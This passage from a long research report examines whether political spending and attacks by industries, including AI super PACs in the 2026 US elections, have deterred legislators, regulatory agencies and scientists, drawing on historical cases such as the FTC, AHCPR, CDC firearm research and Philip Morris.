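| Opposing Democrats | $8.2 million | 22% |
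| Opposing Republicans | $0 | 0% |

The network spent a total of $8.2 million opposing Democrats, which matches what it spent against Bores. To the nearest $100,000, he was the only candidate it attacked in the entire election. A legislator who feared that Bores was the first of many would have been wrong, at least in 2026. According to Stan, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

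The threat remains because Leading the Future finished with just over $20 million, enough for two more campaigns like the one against Bores. It may also have chosen safe seats to build friendships rather than out of fear of losing. White found the same pattern in AI as in crypto, where the candidates who won with the industry's support were always likely to win, and most of the money in competitive races went to losers.

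Supporters of regulation have also begun to attack sitting legislators. In October the Democratic group Tomorrow Together announced $2.5 million in advertisements against two Republican senators, Jon Husted of Ohio and Roger Marshall of Kansas, according to *Democratic pro-AI regulation PAC spends against Senate Republicans* (Gold, 2026). Husted lost to Sherrod Brown, but the $2.5 million was split across two states and was small compared with what the crypto industry spent to stop Brown. Such spending could discourage people from opposing AI laws, if the spending against Bores could discourage them from sponsoring such laws.

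All these sums come from a small group of donors. AI developers, investors and executives on both sides had given more than $180 million to the industry's political groups by September, according to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026). The centre, which campaigns for stricter election-spending laws, argues that this money drowns out ordinary voters. The 2026 ballot measures on data centres suggest that it did not always drown them out that year.

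### What happened to AI bills

Legislators have kept writing AI laws. The National Conference of State Legislatures reported that legislators in all 50 states introduced AI bills in 2025 and that 38 states enacted about 100 measures. These totals are weak evidence about deterrence because they include many uncontroversial bills, such as those on fake sexual images or state agencies' use of AI. The laws most likely to provoke developers are a small part of the total and could become rarer even as it grew.

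Leading the Future's money and threats did not stop California or New York from enacting safety laws for the most advanced models. Newsom signed SB 53 a month after the network launched, and Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December, a month after the network named Bores as its target.

But the RAISE Act became weaker before Hochul signed it. CNBC reports that she persuaded legislators to relax the reporting requirements and cut the penalties. The maximum fine fell from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation, and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones. The changes brought the law closer to California's and won over Leading the Future.

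New York's RAISE Act is the clearest case of a weakened AI bill, but the reason for the change is uncertain. Governor Hochul was going to face voters in 2026 and may have wanted to avoid a fight with a group that had $100 million. But companies had also lobbied against the bill through ordinary channels, California's SB 53 offered a model that the industry could accept, and the Trump administration was pressing states not to regulate AI. Similar rules in both states would also be easier for companies to follow. Bores was already a target when he accepted the changes, but he kept campaigning on the law and called it the strongest in the country. Lobbying and the wish to match California seem more likely explanations than fear of election spending.

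Leading the Future attacked the person who led the campaign for a strict law, but it ignored a co-sponsor in the same primary and accepted the milder final version. This fits the signal that Kovacevich described. A legislator frightened by that signal might still co-sponsor AI bills but refuse to be the main author, or might let companies see the draft first. Counts of bills and co-sponsors would not show either reaction.

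Some such reactions would also be hard to condemn, because a legislator who consults developers may find real mistakes in a draft bill. Critics of SB 1047 claimed to have found such mistakes in it.

### What legislators say

The legislators who have spoken publicly about the pressure have mostly been defiant. Bores complained before the primary that the spending would deter other lawmakers from regulating the industry. After losing, he said that its sponsors had set out "to make people afraid to stand up to them" but had learned how ready people were to push back. He had reason to say both things, since the warning helped to attract support and the later claim made defeat easier to accept.

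Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative in Utah whose AI transparency bill had angered the White House, criticised AI super PACs and "tech oligarch" money while campaigning for the state Senate. He won in June and promised to continue working on AI. Axios concluded that challenging the industry was not proving politically toxic. Fiefia's case adds a Republican from outside New York and California to the evidence, but he did not face an $8 million campaign. Legislators who defy the industry are also easier to find than those who quietly dropped a bill, who would gain little by saying so.

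State legislators may worry more about other donors than about Leading the Future, which has concentrated on Congress. Meta has funded super PACs to influence AI policy in Texas and California, and both Meta and Google have supported another that works on California legislative races, according to WYSU. Leading the Future also funded a group supporting Byron Donalds for governor of Florida, where legislators have been arguing about AI rules. State legislative campaigns usually cost far less than congressional ones, so a sum that would hardly matter in a congressional race in Manhattan could have a large effect on them. This spending may have received less attention because nobody in these races became as famous as Bores, but it could be a more serious threat to state legislators, who write most American AI laws.

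The evidence from Congress is no clearer. Kovacevich told WYSU that little work was going into national AI standards before the elections. This could reflect fear of both networks, but Congress was failing to agree on most other subjects too. Carson saw more AI bills, and more discussion of them, as concern about powerful models grew. Republican leaders had also tried several times to override state AI laws, the main goal of the Leading the Future network, and had failed each time.

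### What nobody has measured

Nobody has published a comparison of AI bills in the states where these groups spent heavily and similar states where they did not. Such a comparison would need to cover which legislators were willing to be the main author of a safety bill before and after November 2025, what each draft required, and which requirements were removed before the vote.

News of the Bores campaign reached legislators everywhere, however, so no state would make a clean comparison. Federal pressure on states to drop AI laws increased at about the same time, which could make the campaign seem to have deterred legislators more than it did. Public anger about data centres also grew and made regulation more popular, which could hide a real deterrent effect.

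An anonymous survey could ask legislators about bills they had considered and abandoned, as Kempner asked health researchers about studies they had dropped. It should include legislators who never sponsored an AI bill, because the effect may be strongest on them. It should also ask whether the prospect of help from Public First made them bolder, and whether groups like Tomorrow Together had discouraged them from opposing a bill they thought was bad.

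The sessions that begin in January 2027 will be the first in which legislators know the results of the 2026 races. If they feared AI money because they believed it wins elections, more of them should now be willing to lead on strict bills. If they still hold back, the November defeats may have mattered less to them than the fear of being singled out for attack by Leading the Future.

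## Whether attacks have deterred regulatory agencies

Unelected agency officials depend on elected legislators for their budgets and powers. An industry that dislikes an agency's work can ask allied legislators to cut the agency's budget, or it can sue. Three American agencies lost money or powers after angering an industry or its supporters, and all three gave up most of the disputed work. Tobacco companies that sued governments had less success.

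### Advertising to children

In April 1978 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices in the United States, proposed three limits on television advertising to children. The first would have banned all advertisements to children too young to understand that advertisements are meant to sell. The second would have banned advertisements to older children for the sugary foods most likely to rot their teeth. The third would have required companies advertising other sugary foods to older children to also pay for health or nutrition messages.

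Westen (2006), who ran the proceeding for the FTC, reports in *Government Regulation of Food Marketing to Children* that the industries opposed to the plan raised $16 million to fight it, equal to a quarter of the agency's budget. Cereal, sugar, toy and broadcasting companies took part, as did cigarette companies, which feared they would be next.

A trial court disqualified the FTC's chairman, Michael Pertschuk, from the proceeding for bias because he had spoken publicly about the problems of advertising to children. He won on appeal but withdrew so that the proceeding would look fair. The Washington Post, which usually supported the agency, wrote that the plan would turn it into a "great national nanny". In a lecture, Pertschuk (1981) argued that this ridicule showed the industries that the proceeding was "fair political game" and members of Congress that they could attack it at little risk.

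The FTC needed Congress to renew its authorisation every three years, and business groups focused on the renewal bill (Riegel, 1981, *The FTC in the 1980's*). Congress let the agency's funding lapse in the spring of 1980, and the FTC briefly shut down. Then in May, the *Federal Trade Commission Improvements Act of 1980* (U.S. Congress, 1980) barred the agency from basing any rule in its children's advertising proceeding, or a similar one, on the argument that the advertising was unfair. The FTC could still argue that the advertising was deceptive, but in 1981, under a new chairman appointed by President Ronald Reagan, it dropped the proceeding without adopting any rule.

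Westen says the FTC stopped "primarily for political reasons", but he admits that the staff could not write a workable ban. Young children watched the same programmes as everyone else, and only *Captain Kangaroo* had an audience that was about half young children. To cover Saturday-morning television, the ban would have had to apply wherever young children made up about 19 per cent of the audience, which would have included many programmes with mostly older viewers. The staff also struggled to define the foods that caused tooth decay, since dried fruit and potato crisps were among the worst.

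In *Advertising to Kids and the FTC*, Beales (2004), then the agency's director of consumer protection, blamed the FTC's overreach more than the industry's lobbying. The agency had other opponents too. A dispute over whether Congress should be able to veto its rules had held up its funding since 1977, before it proposed the advertising limits. The 1980 law also cut back its authority over funeral homes and insurance.

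The drafting problems would probably have defeated the broadest ban even without any attack on the FTC. But the FTC also adopted none of its smaller proposals, such as limiting the number of advertisements in children's programmes. The loss of its power to call the advertising unfair, followed by the arrival of a hostile chairman, explains that better than the drafting problems do.

The effects on the FTC lasted. Congress did not reauthorise the agency for more than a decade after 1981. It continued to bring cases over misleading toy advertisements, but it wrote rules on children's use of premium-rate telephone lines and on their online privacy only after Congress had passed laws on both subjects. When campaigners called for limits on junk-food advertising in the early 2000s, Beales cited the 1978 proceeding as an "important lesson that the FTC learned". The lesson may have been partly fear,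 but he also believed that parents, rather than the government, should decide what their children watched.

### The back-pain guideline

Congress created the Agency for Health Care Policy and Research (AHCPR) in 1989 to study which medical treatments worked and to sponsor guidelines for doctors. It could not regulate anyone, but as the magazine article *Newtered* explains, Medicare and private insurers might stop paying for an operation if the agency found it was no better than other treatments.

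A research team funded by AHCPR concluded that no evidence supported spinal fusion, an operation that joins vertebrae, for low-back pain. In December 1994 the agency published *Acute Low Back Problems in Adults* (Bigos, Bowyer and Braen, 1994), a guideline that recommended nonsurgical treatment for most acute cases.

The North American Spine Society criticised the agency's research methods and accused it of wasting public money. Neil Kahanovitz, a back surgeon, founded a lobbying group called the Center for Patient Advocacy, which organised letters to Congress. A history of the agency, quoted in The New Republic's *The North American Spine Society Has A Track Record*, recounts how Kahanovitz used personal contacts to win over House Republicans, one of whom employed one of his patients. Deyo, who had helped to write the guideline, says in *Hope or Hype* that Sofamor Danek, a company that made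 screws for spinal fusion, sought an injunction to block it. The lawsuit failed, according to Meier's *New Effort Reopens a Medical Minefield*.

The threat to the agency's budget was more serious:

| Date | What happened | AHCPR's annual budget |
|---|---|---|
| Fiscal year 1995 | Budget before the cuts | $163 million |
| Summer 1995 | House budget plan assumed abolition | $0 |
| Summer 1995 | House spending bill | About half |
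| April 1996 | Final budget for fiscal year 1996 | $125.3 million |
| June 1996 | House subcommittee cut $19 million, then restored it the same day | $125 million |
| 1999 | Bill pending in Congress | $250 million |

*Practice Guidelines* (Jaggar, 1995), testimony by an official of Congress's audit office, gives the 1995 budget. The two House proposals appear in trade headlines, Pink Sheet's *FDA's FY 1996 spending bill passes unamended by House panel* and The Gray Sheet's *AHCPR funding cut in half in House bill; ATP elimination also approved*. Deyo recalls that the House bill gave the agency nothing, but he may have been thinking of the earlier budget plan. AHCPR (1996) announced a final cut of about 23 per cent. The agency's spokeswoman later told Managed Care's *Washington Watch* (1999) that "we were cut in half", but the House had only proposed a cut that large.

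On 30 April 1996 the agency's head, Clifton Gaus, told the House subcommittee controlling its budget that the agency would stop developing guidelines. AHCPR (1996) said it was stopping because users wanted scientific evidence from which to write their own guidelines. The Consortium of Social Science Associations (1996), which lobbies for research funding, reported that Gaus was responding to concerns the subcommittee had raised the year before, while Deyo blames intimidation.

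The agency had good reasons to stop issuing guidelines. Jaggar had found that experts admired its methods but that doctors made little use of its first guidelines. One doctor estimated that reading a full guideline took about five hours. The depression guideline was 327 pages long, while a large health plan's version was 44. Doctors could also choose from more than 24,000 guidelines by other organisations.

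But when Jaggar testified in July 1995, the agency still planned to keep its guidelines and make them shorter and clearer. Over the next nine months, its funding was so uncertain that it cut payments to researchers it was already supporting. The threat to the agency's survival explains why it gave up the guidelines better than their faults do, although those faults can explain why it wanted to change them.

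The spine surgeons were also lucky in their timing. Eye surgeons had attacked AHCPR's cataract research in 1993, when Democrats controlled Congress, but the dispute never threatened the agency's budget. It ended when the surgeons found that the agency's data helped them answer claims that they operated too often. By 1995 Republicans controlled Congress and were looking for programmes to cut, and many already distrusted the agency.

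AHCPR survived because doctors' groups, insurers and researchers lobbied for it. In AHCPR's *Media Advisory Regarding FY97 Funding* (June 1996), Gaus credited "broad-based support from the health care industry" for the restored $19 million. Three years later Congress took the word "policy" out of the agency's name and reauthorised it with overwhelming support, according to *AHCPR and the changing politics of health services research* (2003).

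The agency lost the power to advise doctors but continued to review the medical evidence behind such advice. Some of its defenders didn't want the guidelines back. An official of the health insurers' association told Managed Care that the agency had got "a little too close to practice guidelines". Insurers feared that such guidelines could force them to pay for more treatments.

### Firearm research after 1996

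The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the main US public health agency, opened a centre for injury research in 1992. Some research it funded linked guns in the home to a higher risk of homicide. The National Rifle Association (NRA), a gun owners' group that also receives money from gun makers, lobbied Congress to abolish the centre. The Consortium of Social Science Associations reported in 1996 that firearm research took up less than 5 per cent of the CDC's spending on injuries.

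At a hearing that spring, Republican members of Congress accused the centre of pursuing political goals. They had some grounds for suspicion, because its director, Mark Rosenberg, had said in 1994 that he wanted to change how Americans saw guns, as campaigners had done with cigarettes. The subcommittee's chairman also asked for researchers' data, which was reasonable scrutiny. It was much harder to justify trying to close the centre, which mostly studied car crashes, falls, fires and drownings.

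Congress kept the centre but took $2.6 million from its budget, the amount the centre had spent on firearm research the year before, and reserved the money for research on brain injuries. It also passed the Dickey Amendment, named after Representative Jay Dickey of Arkansas, which barred the centre from using any of its money to "advocate or promote gun control".

The amendment did not ban research on guns, but it didn't explain where research ended and advocacy began. Ladapo, Rodwin and colleagues write in *Scientific Publications on Firearms in Youth Before and After Congressional Action* that it left officials and researchers unsure what they could study. Mayors Against Illegal Guns, a gun-control group, calculated that the CDC's spending on firearm-injury research fell by 96 per cent, to about $100,000 a year by 2012. After the school shooting at Sandy Hook that December, President Barack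 Obama ordered the CDC to resume the research. According to Vice's *The Gun Lobby Is Suffocating Firearm Research*, he asked Congress for $10 million to fund it in every budget from 2014 to 2017 and was refused each time.

Stark and Shah (2017), in *Funding and Publication of Research on Gun Violence and Other Leading Causes*, compared gun violence with other common causes of death. They took the 30 leading causes and used each one's death rate to predict how much federal research money it would receive and how many publications there would be about it. Their model for funding had the form

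ln(funding) = a + b × ln(death rate).

The logarithms let the model compare causes whose death rates and funding differ enormously. Gun violence fell far below both predictions for roughly 2004 to 2015:

| | Predicted | Actual | Actual as share of predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal research funding | $1.4 billion | $22 million | 1.6% |
| Publications | 38,897 | 1,738 | 4.5% |

Relative to deaths, gun violence had the fewest publications of the 30 causes and the second-lowest funding. Stark and Shah also noted that it killed about as many people as sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, but received less than 1 per cent as much research funding. The Trace (2017) reported that this comparison angered critics. The comparison is weak because sepsis lends itself to expensive laboratory research in a way that shootings do not.

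The study cannot show how much of the gap the Dickey Amendment caused, since its data begin eight years after the amendment passed. Falls had even less funding relative to deaths, although no lobby was trying to stop research on them. Continuing the CDC's $2.6 million a year in firearm research would have added only about $31 million over 12 years, bringing the total to less than 4 per cent of the predicted amount. The amendment could explain most of the gap only if the CDC's spending would otherwise have grown enormously.

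The fall in the CDC's own spending is better evidence of deterrence. Congress later extended similar wording to the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government's main funder of medical research, but the NIH continued to fund some research on gun violence. Only the CDC had lost money over the subject and faced a campaign to close one of its centres, which suggests that it was responding to the threat more than to the law.

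Dickey himself came to support research on gun violence. In 2018 Congress clarified that the CDC was free to study its causes, and in December 2019 it provided $25 million for the following year, split equally between the CDC and the NIH. The research had needed money and political permission, and it received both while the Dickey Amendment remained in force.

### Political spending and nuclear inspections

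An agency may also go easy on a company that has not attacked it. *Flexing Muscle* (Gordon and Hafer, 2005) argues that companies use political spending partly to show regulators that they are willing to fight. Politicians control an agency's budget and powers, so a company with allies in Congress can hurt an agency that takes action against it.

An example with invented numbers shows how the threat of retaliation could deter an agency. Suppose that an inspection takes the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which oversees US nuclear plants, 1 unit of effort, and that correcting a violation is worth 10 units. At an ordinary plant, an inspection has a 30 per cent chance of finding a violation, so its expected value is 0.3 × 10 = 3 units, and the NRC inspects. A second plant has a 45 per cent chance of a violation, but its owner would fight any penalty through Congress, which would take the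 NRC another 8 units of effort. The expected value of an inspection there is only 0.45 × (10 − 8) = 0.9 units. That is less than the 1 unit of effort an inspection takes, so the NRC does not inspect the second plant, even though it is more likely to have a violation.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission cannot see which companies would fight, so it looks at their political spending. This spending is a believable signal only if companies that would not fight find it too expensive to copy. Gordon and Hafer's model predicts that large donors will comply less with the rules than small donors, but that regulators will monitor the large donors less. It also predicts that companies with publicly visible problems will cut their political spending.

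Gordon and Hafer tested these predictions using data on NRC inspections of 63 privately operated nuclear plants and the political spending of their parent companies. They found strong evidence for the first prediction and qualified support for the second. The first result matters more here because it would be hard to explain if the NRC inspected donors less only because their plants were safer.

The study covers only one industry. Companies also chose how much to spend, so another difference between them, such as their size or the age of their plants, could affect both spending and inspections. Compliance is hard to measure at plants that receive fewer inspections, because inspectors find many of the violations.

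There is similar evidence from the Environmental Protection Agency. Tulane University's *New study shows politically connected firms receive preferential treatment from EPA* describes research that found politically connected companies faced fewer enforcement actions and lower fines. The difference was greater for major donors and for large employers in a politician's home state, which the politician might want to protect even without a donation.

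Regulators can also be lenient out of sympathy rather than fear. In 2001 the NRC let the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio postpone a safety inspection, and workers later found a deep hole in the lid of its reactor vessel. The agency's inspector general concluded that the NRC had largely wanted to "lessen the financial impact" on the owner, according to ProPublica's *U.S. Nuclear Regulator Lets Industry Write Rules*. The NRC's chairman disagreed and said the delay had good technical grounds. Neither explanation involved a threat, and as in Leaver's model of electricity regulators, companies may benefit from an agency's caution without retaliating against anyone.

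### Philip Morris and plain cigarette packs

The best-known examples in the debate over regulatory chill are two investment-treaty cases that Philip Morris brought against governments over cigarette packaging.

In 2008 and 2009 Uruguay limited each cigarette brand to a single variety and required health warnings to cover 80 per cent of the pack. Philip Morris filed a claim in 2010 under a treaty between Uruguay and Switzerland, and eventually asked for about $22 million. Uruguay's government considered relaxing the rules but kept them after a foundation offered to help pay for its defence. In July 2016 the tribunal rejected all the claims and ordered Philip Morris to pay $7 million towards Uruguay's costs. One of the three arbitrators thought the single-variety rule was unfair to the company. Uruguay later required plain packs, which have no logos or brand colours.

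Australia passed the first plain-packaging law in 2011. Philip Morris's Hong Kong company sued under a treaty between Australia and Hong Kong, but it had acquired the Australian business only in February 2011, ten months after the government announced its plan. In December 2015 the tribunal refused to hear the case, ruling that restructuring a company to sue over a foreseeable dispute was an abuse of rights. It did not decide whether plain packaging broke the treaty. Australia kept its law throughout, but it recovered only about half its legal costs, and taxpayers paid the remaining A$12 million or so.

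The lawsuits had more effect in New Zealand, which Philip Morris had not sued. In February 2013 its government announced that it would require plain packs but might delay the law until the cases against Australia were decided. A parliamentary committee supported the bill in August 2014, but Parliament did not pass it until September 2016, nine months after Australia's victory. The packs reached shops in 2018.

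The government gave legal risk as a reason for waiting, which is clear evidence that litigation caused at least some of the delay. But the threat affected governments differently. Ireland and the United Kingdom passed their own plain-packaging laws in March 2015, before the tribunal had ruled. New Zealand did not wait for every case to end either, as its Parliament voted while the World Trade Organization was still considering complaints against Australia.

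New Zealand's delay may have been the sound risk management that Berge and Berger describe, but it also left smokers there without a health measure for longer. Philip Morris benefited from its lawsuit even though it lost the case.

### Budgets, personal attacks and lawsuits

| Target | Main pressure | Work given up or delayed | How long |
|---|---|---|---|
| FTC | Funding lapse and loss of powers | Limits on food advertising to children | Since 1981 |
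| AHCPR | Budget cut and threat of abolition | Guidelines for doctors | Since 1996 |
| CDC | Budget cut and threat to its injury centre | Most firearm research | About 23 years |
| New Zealand | Lawsuits against Australia | Plain cigarette packs | About three and a half years |
| Uruguay and Australia | Lawsuits against them | None | – |

Budget threats worked best, probably because each agency could lose much more than the disputed work was worth to it. AHCPR spent about $6 million a year on guidelines but risked losing its whole budget of $163 million, about 27 times as much. The CDC spent $2.6 million on firearm research, while its injury programme had about 17 times as much, $43.7 million in 1995, according to the U.S. House of Representatives' *House Report 104-209*. An official who cared about the rest of the agency's work had good reason to give up the small part under attack. Santa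 Cruz made the same kind of choice when it dropped its soda tax to protect its sales tax revenue.

Budget threats also last longer than lawsuits. After the ruling in Australia's favour, New Zealand knew that one of the main risks had passed. But Congress decides every year on funding for most agencies, including those that work on AI, so an agency that survives one budget fight may face another the next year.

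Personal attacks seem to have mattered less. The FTC lost one of its five votes when Pertschuk withdrew, but the proceeding went on without him. Ridicule of the agency may have done more damage by persuading legislators that they could safely cut its powers.

Congress took money or powers from the three American agencies, and it is entitled to decide what they do. Many members sincerely thought that the FTC had overreached or that the CDC was campaigning against guns. But cutting an agency's overall budget is a crude way to correct one project. Congress could have ended AHCPR's guidelines directly and left the rest of its research alone.

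Agencies may also give in less often than these cases suggest, because the cases are famous for ending that way. AHCPR's cataract research survived the eye surgeons' attack in 1993, but few people remember that episode. A study of agencies as systematic as Berge and Berger's count of investor claims would have to include every serious attempt to cut an agency's budget over its oversight work, successful or not.

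## Whether attacks have deterred scientists

The campaign against the CDC's firearm research cut off money for a whole subject, but attackers more often single out individual scientists or small groups. Those targeted may stop the work, or may continue and lose time, money or health. In either case, colleagues who were not attacked may avoid the subject, and this effect is the hardest to observe.

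### Attacks on health researchers

Evans-Reeves and colleagues at the University of Bath were the first to compare attacks on researchers and campaigners across the tobacco, alcohol and ultra-processed food industries. In February 2022 they searched six databases for work published since 2000 on industry threats, attacks or interference. They then followed up citations, searched news reports and checked the websites of 29 organisations. Of the 64 sources they ended up with, 41 were peer-reviewed articles and most of the rest were blogs and newspaper stories. Forty covered tobacco, 25 covered ultra-processed food (including soft drinks and baby formula) and six covered alcohol.

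| Tactic | Sources describing it | Share of the 64 |
|---|---|---|
| Public discrediting | 32 | 50% |
| Legal threats or lawsuits | 14 | 22% |
| Surveillance | 10 | 16% |
| Complaints to authorities | 9 | 14% |
| Freedom-of-information requests | 8 | 13% |
| Complaints to the target or an employer | 6 | 9% |
| Violence or threats of it | 6 | 9% |
| Bribery | 3 | 5% |
| Cyberattacks | 2 | 3% |
| Burglary | 1 | 2% |

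In 23 of the 32 sources on public discrediting, the attackers included front groups, paid consultants or others with links to an industry. Companies attacked in their own names in nine of the sources. Nobody has established who was behind the most violent incidents, such as a 2012 raid in Nigeria in which intruders killed two men at the home of a tobacco-control campaigner who had criticised the industry in the media.

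These figures count publications rather than incidents, so they do not show how often attacks happen. One newspaper article about soda-tax campaigners in Latin America contributes to five rows of the table. Nobody knows how many people work on these subjects, so we also cannot calculate what share of them have been attacked. Tobacco may dominate the table partly because lawsuits forced tobacco companies to open their files.

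The review also defines intimidation broadly, as anything that makes a person feel frightened or threatened. It therefore includes some acts that may have been justified, such as a libel suit that a food company won against a Swiss group over the translated title of a report, and a detailed critique of a scientist's research with a request for the data. The University of Bath discloses that Vital Strategies and Bloomberg Philanthropies, which both support tobacco control, helped pay for the review, but says they had no say in its design or conclusions.

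There is less evidence on the effects of attacks than on the tactics used, since 24 of the 64 sources did not discuss effects. The others describe researchers who lost time answering complaints and records requests, and campaigners who turned from smoke-free laws to less effective programmes to help individuals quit. Targets called the abuse "wearying" and "distressing", and one group spent $20,000 of its own money. Evans-Reeves and colleagues concluded that intimidation had a chilling effect, but most targets whose reactions were recorded carried on or fought back. Only two sources mentioned staff leaving their jobs, but people who leave rarely write about why, so the true number is probably higher.

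### Scientists named in Congress

Kempner was better placed to measure deterrence because she knew the name of every target. The attackers in her study were politicians and a campaign group rather than an industry, but her results show how scientists react to a threat to their funding from any source.

In July 2003 Representative Patrick Toomey of Pennsylvania proposed cancelling five NIH grants, four of them for research on sexual behaviour. The House rejected the proposal by two votes. That October a congressional staff member sent the NIH a longer list by mistake, naming 157 researchers. The Traditional Values Coalition, a conservative Christian lobbying group, later said it had written the list. The NIH reviewed every grant and defended them all.

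Two or three years later, Kempner interviewed 30 of the researchers for about an hour each and used their answers to design her survey. The 82 who replied, out of 162, described the following changes:

| Change because of the controversy | Share of the 82 | Approximate number | Share of all 162 if nobody else did it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removed sensitive words from applications | 51% | 42 | 26% |
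| Dropped studies or did not renew them | 17% | 14 | 9% |
| Reframed studies to be less sensitive | 7% | 6 | 4% |
| Changed jobs | 5% | 4 | 2% |

The last column gives a minimum, since it assumes that the 80 researchers who did not reply changed nothing. Even on that assumption, about one target in 11 gave up a study, although none had lost a grant. Of the four who changed jobs, two moved to research posts with guaranteed salaries, one went abroad and one left academic research.

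NIH staff often recommended removing words such as "gay" or "needle-exchange" from titles. This need not affect the research, but one researcher said that following such advice could mean "doing a different project". The topics researchers avoided included abortion, condom use and adolescent sexual health.

About 71 per cent of respondents agreed that the controversy had created a chilling effect, but only 34 per cent thought that it had reduced their own chances of NIH funding. Kempner attributes this gap to their belief that self-censorship would protect them. Even researchers who were proud to be on the list censored themselves. Job security had no visible effect, although her sample was too small to rule one out.

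Kempner warns that she could not prove the controversy caused these changes, since people were recalling decisions from years before. Her sample may also be skewed in either direction. Three people refused to take part because they feared somebody might subpoena the data, while eight were especially keen to talk.

### Herbert Needleman and the lead industry

In 1979 Herbert Needleman, a paediatrician then at Harvard, reported that children with more lead in their baby teeth scored lower on IQ tests, even without symptoms of poisoning. The finding helped persuade the US government to phase out leaded petrol in the mid-1980s, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Dr. Herbert L. Needleman, pediatrician who exposed dangers of lead poisoning, dies* (2017).

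Needleman gives his own account of the attack in *Salem Comes to the National Institutes of Health* (1992). The lead industry's research organisation had asked for his data soon after the study appeared. He refused, but shared the data with other scientists. The Environmental Protection Agency's scientific advisers examined the industry's criticisms in the 1980s, and new analyses of the data confirmed his main result.

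In 1990 the US Department of Justice asked Needleman to help with a lawsuit over lead pollution at Midvale, Utah. Two psychologists, Claire Ernhart and Sandra Scarr, were due to testify for the companies and spent two days examining his computer printouts. The case ended in a $63 million settlement. Ernhart and Scarr then wrote a long document questioning Needleman's scientific conduct, and a lawyer whose firm had represented makers of lead additives for petrol sent it to the NIH. Defence lawyers in other lead cases also received copies.

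The NIH told the University of Pittsburgh, where Needleman now worked, to investigate him. A preliminary panel found no fraud but said it could not rule out misrepresentation. The university refused Needleman's requests for outside experts and an open hearing. It agreed to an open hearing only after the faculty voted for one, almost 400 scientists signed a petition and Needleman went to court. When Scarr testified in April 1992, she agreed that she had grounds for suspicion but no specific charge of misconduct. The hearing board unanimously cleared Needleman the following month.

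The federal Office of Research Integrity finished its own investigation in 1994. It also found no misconduct, but it concluded that Needleman had misrepresented how he did the research and had published inaccurate graphs, according to Sklaroff's *Health Column* (1994) in Education Week. It told him to publish corrections. Valley News (2017) reported that the errors did not affect his conclusions. *Lead Industry Accusations Don't Hold Water* (1994), published in LEAD Action News and written by a campaign group he had helped found, played the errors down as "a few methodological and reporting issues".

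Needleman's accusers were therefore right that the study contained errors, but they did not establish misconduct. His account also does not show that a lead company asked them to complain. But Ernhart had received research money from the industry, and a trust fund paid the two women's legal expenses. They said they did not know who had contributed to it. Scientists normally argue about statistical methods in journals, but the accusation of misconduct put Needleman's career at risk over many of the same points.

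Needleman wrote that an investigation could take up nearly all of a scientist's time, and he had "no original ideas" while his case was pending, according to Goodman's *Scientists Exonerated By ORI Report Lingering Wounds*. His lawsuit against NIH and university officials was still before an appeals court in August 1997, according to the US Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit's *Herbert L. Needleman v. Harold E. Varmus* (1997). But he continued to study lead, and in 1996 he published a study linking lead in children's bones to delinquency, according to the University Times' *Obituary*.

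The complaint against Needleman came too late to save leaded petrol. Its most likely use was in court, where companies facing claims for lead damage could benefit from doubts about his honesty.

### Nancy Olivieri and Apotex

Nancy Olivieri was a blood specialist at the Hospital for Sick Children in Toronto. In the early 1990s she was testing deferiprone, a drug that removes the excess iron that builds up in patients who need regular blood transfusions. Patients could take it by mouth, whereas the standard drug required burdensome infusions under the skin. The drug company Apotex helped pay for her trials. One contract let Apotex control the release of data until a year after the trial ended, which University of Toronto policy allowed at the time.

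In early 1996 Olivieri concluded that deferiprone was losing its effect in some patients, according to a 2001 inquiry report published by CAUT, the Canadian Association of University Teachers. The hospital's research ethics board told her to inform the trial participants. On 24 May Apotex ended both trials and threatened legal action if she told patients or anyone else. In February 1997 she found evidence that the drug might also be scarring patients' livers. She told her patients and the regulators despite further warnings from Apotex.

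Apotex maintained that she had misinterpreted the data and later accused her of breaking the trials' rules. The inquiry held that an investigator who reasonably believes a drug carries a new risk must tell the people taking it, even if other experts disagree.

Neither the hospital nor the university gave Olivieri effective support before 1999. The university was discussing a multimillion-dollar donation from Apotex to help pay for a $92 million research centre. Olivieri was also arguing with hospital managers about resources, and some of them considered her difficult to manage before Apotex made its first threat. In January 1999 the hospital removed her as head of its programme for inherited blood disorders and told her and three colleagues who supported her not to discuss their concerns publicly. Within three weeks, after CAUT, foreign scientists and finally the university intervened, the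 hospital restored her authority and promised to support her financially if Apotex sued.

CAUT had already taken Olivieri's side when it published the inquiry's report, but the provincial medical regulator, the College of Physicians and Surgeons of Ontario, also supported her. The hospital's medical committee had complained that she kept giving patients deferiprone after drafting a warning about it, and that she may have ordered liver biopsies for research rather than treatment. The college's *Complaints Committee Decision and Reasons* (2001) sets out both sides' accounts. CAUT reported that the college concluded she had stopped using the drug "in a timely and expedient way" and in her patients' best interests.

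Gideon Koren, one of the hospital's main witnesses against Olivieri, had worked on the trials with her and continued to receive research money from Apotex. He sent anonymous letters disparaging her and her supporters, then lied to hide that he had sent them. The college later reprimanded him, according to CAUT.

These findings vindicated Olivieri's conduct but did not settle how useful the drug was. European regulators approved deferiprone in 1999 and US regulators in 2011, for patients whom other treatments did not help enough. The Toronto trials never resumed, so Apotex did stop some research. But Olivieri was still studying the drug in 2019, when she co-wrote *Single-center retrospective study of the effectiveness and toxicity of the oral iron chelating drugs deferiprone and deferasirox*.

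### Stanton Glantz and the tobacco industry

Stanton Glantz, a professor at the University of California, San Francisco, had a more supportive employer. In 1994 an anonymous sender mailed him about 4,000 pages of internal documents from the cigarette maker Brown & Williamson. The documents showed that the company had known for decades that nicotine was addictive and that smoking caused disease. Glantz gave them to the university library, and the company sued the university to get them back. The university fought the case and won, and in July 1995 it put them online.

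That summer the House Appropriations Committee tried to end a National Cancer Institute grant that Glantz was using to study the tobacco industry's influence on state politics. The institute kept funding the work and health organisations defended it, though it was reasonable to ask why a cancer institute was paying for research on campaign contributions.

In 1997 a group called Californians for Scientific Integrity sued the university over Glantz's finding that smoke-free laws did not reduce restaurants' sales. The university defended him again, and a judge dismissed the suit. In 2009 the International Agency for Research on Cancer reviewed the wider evidence and reached the same conclusion about restaurants and bars.

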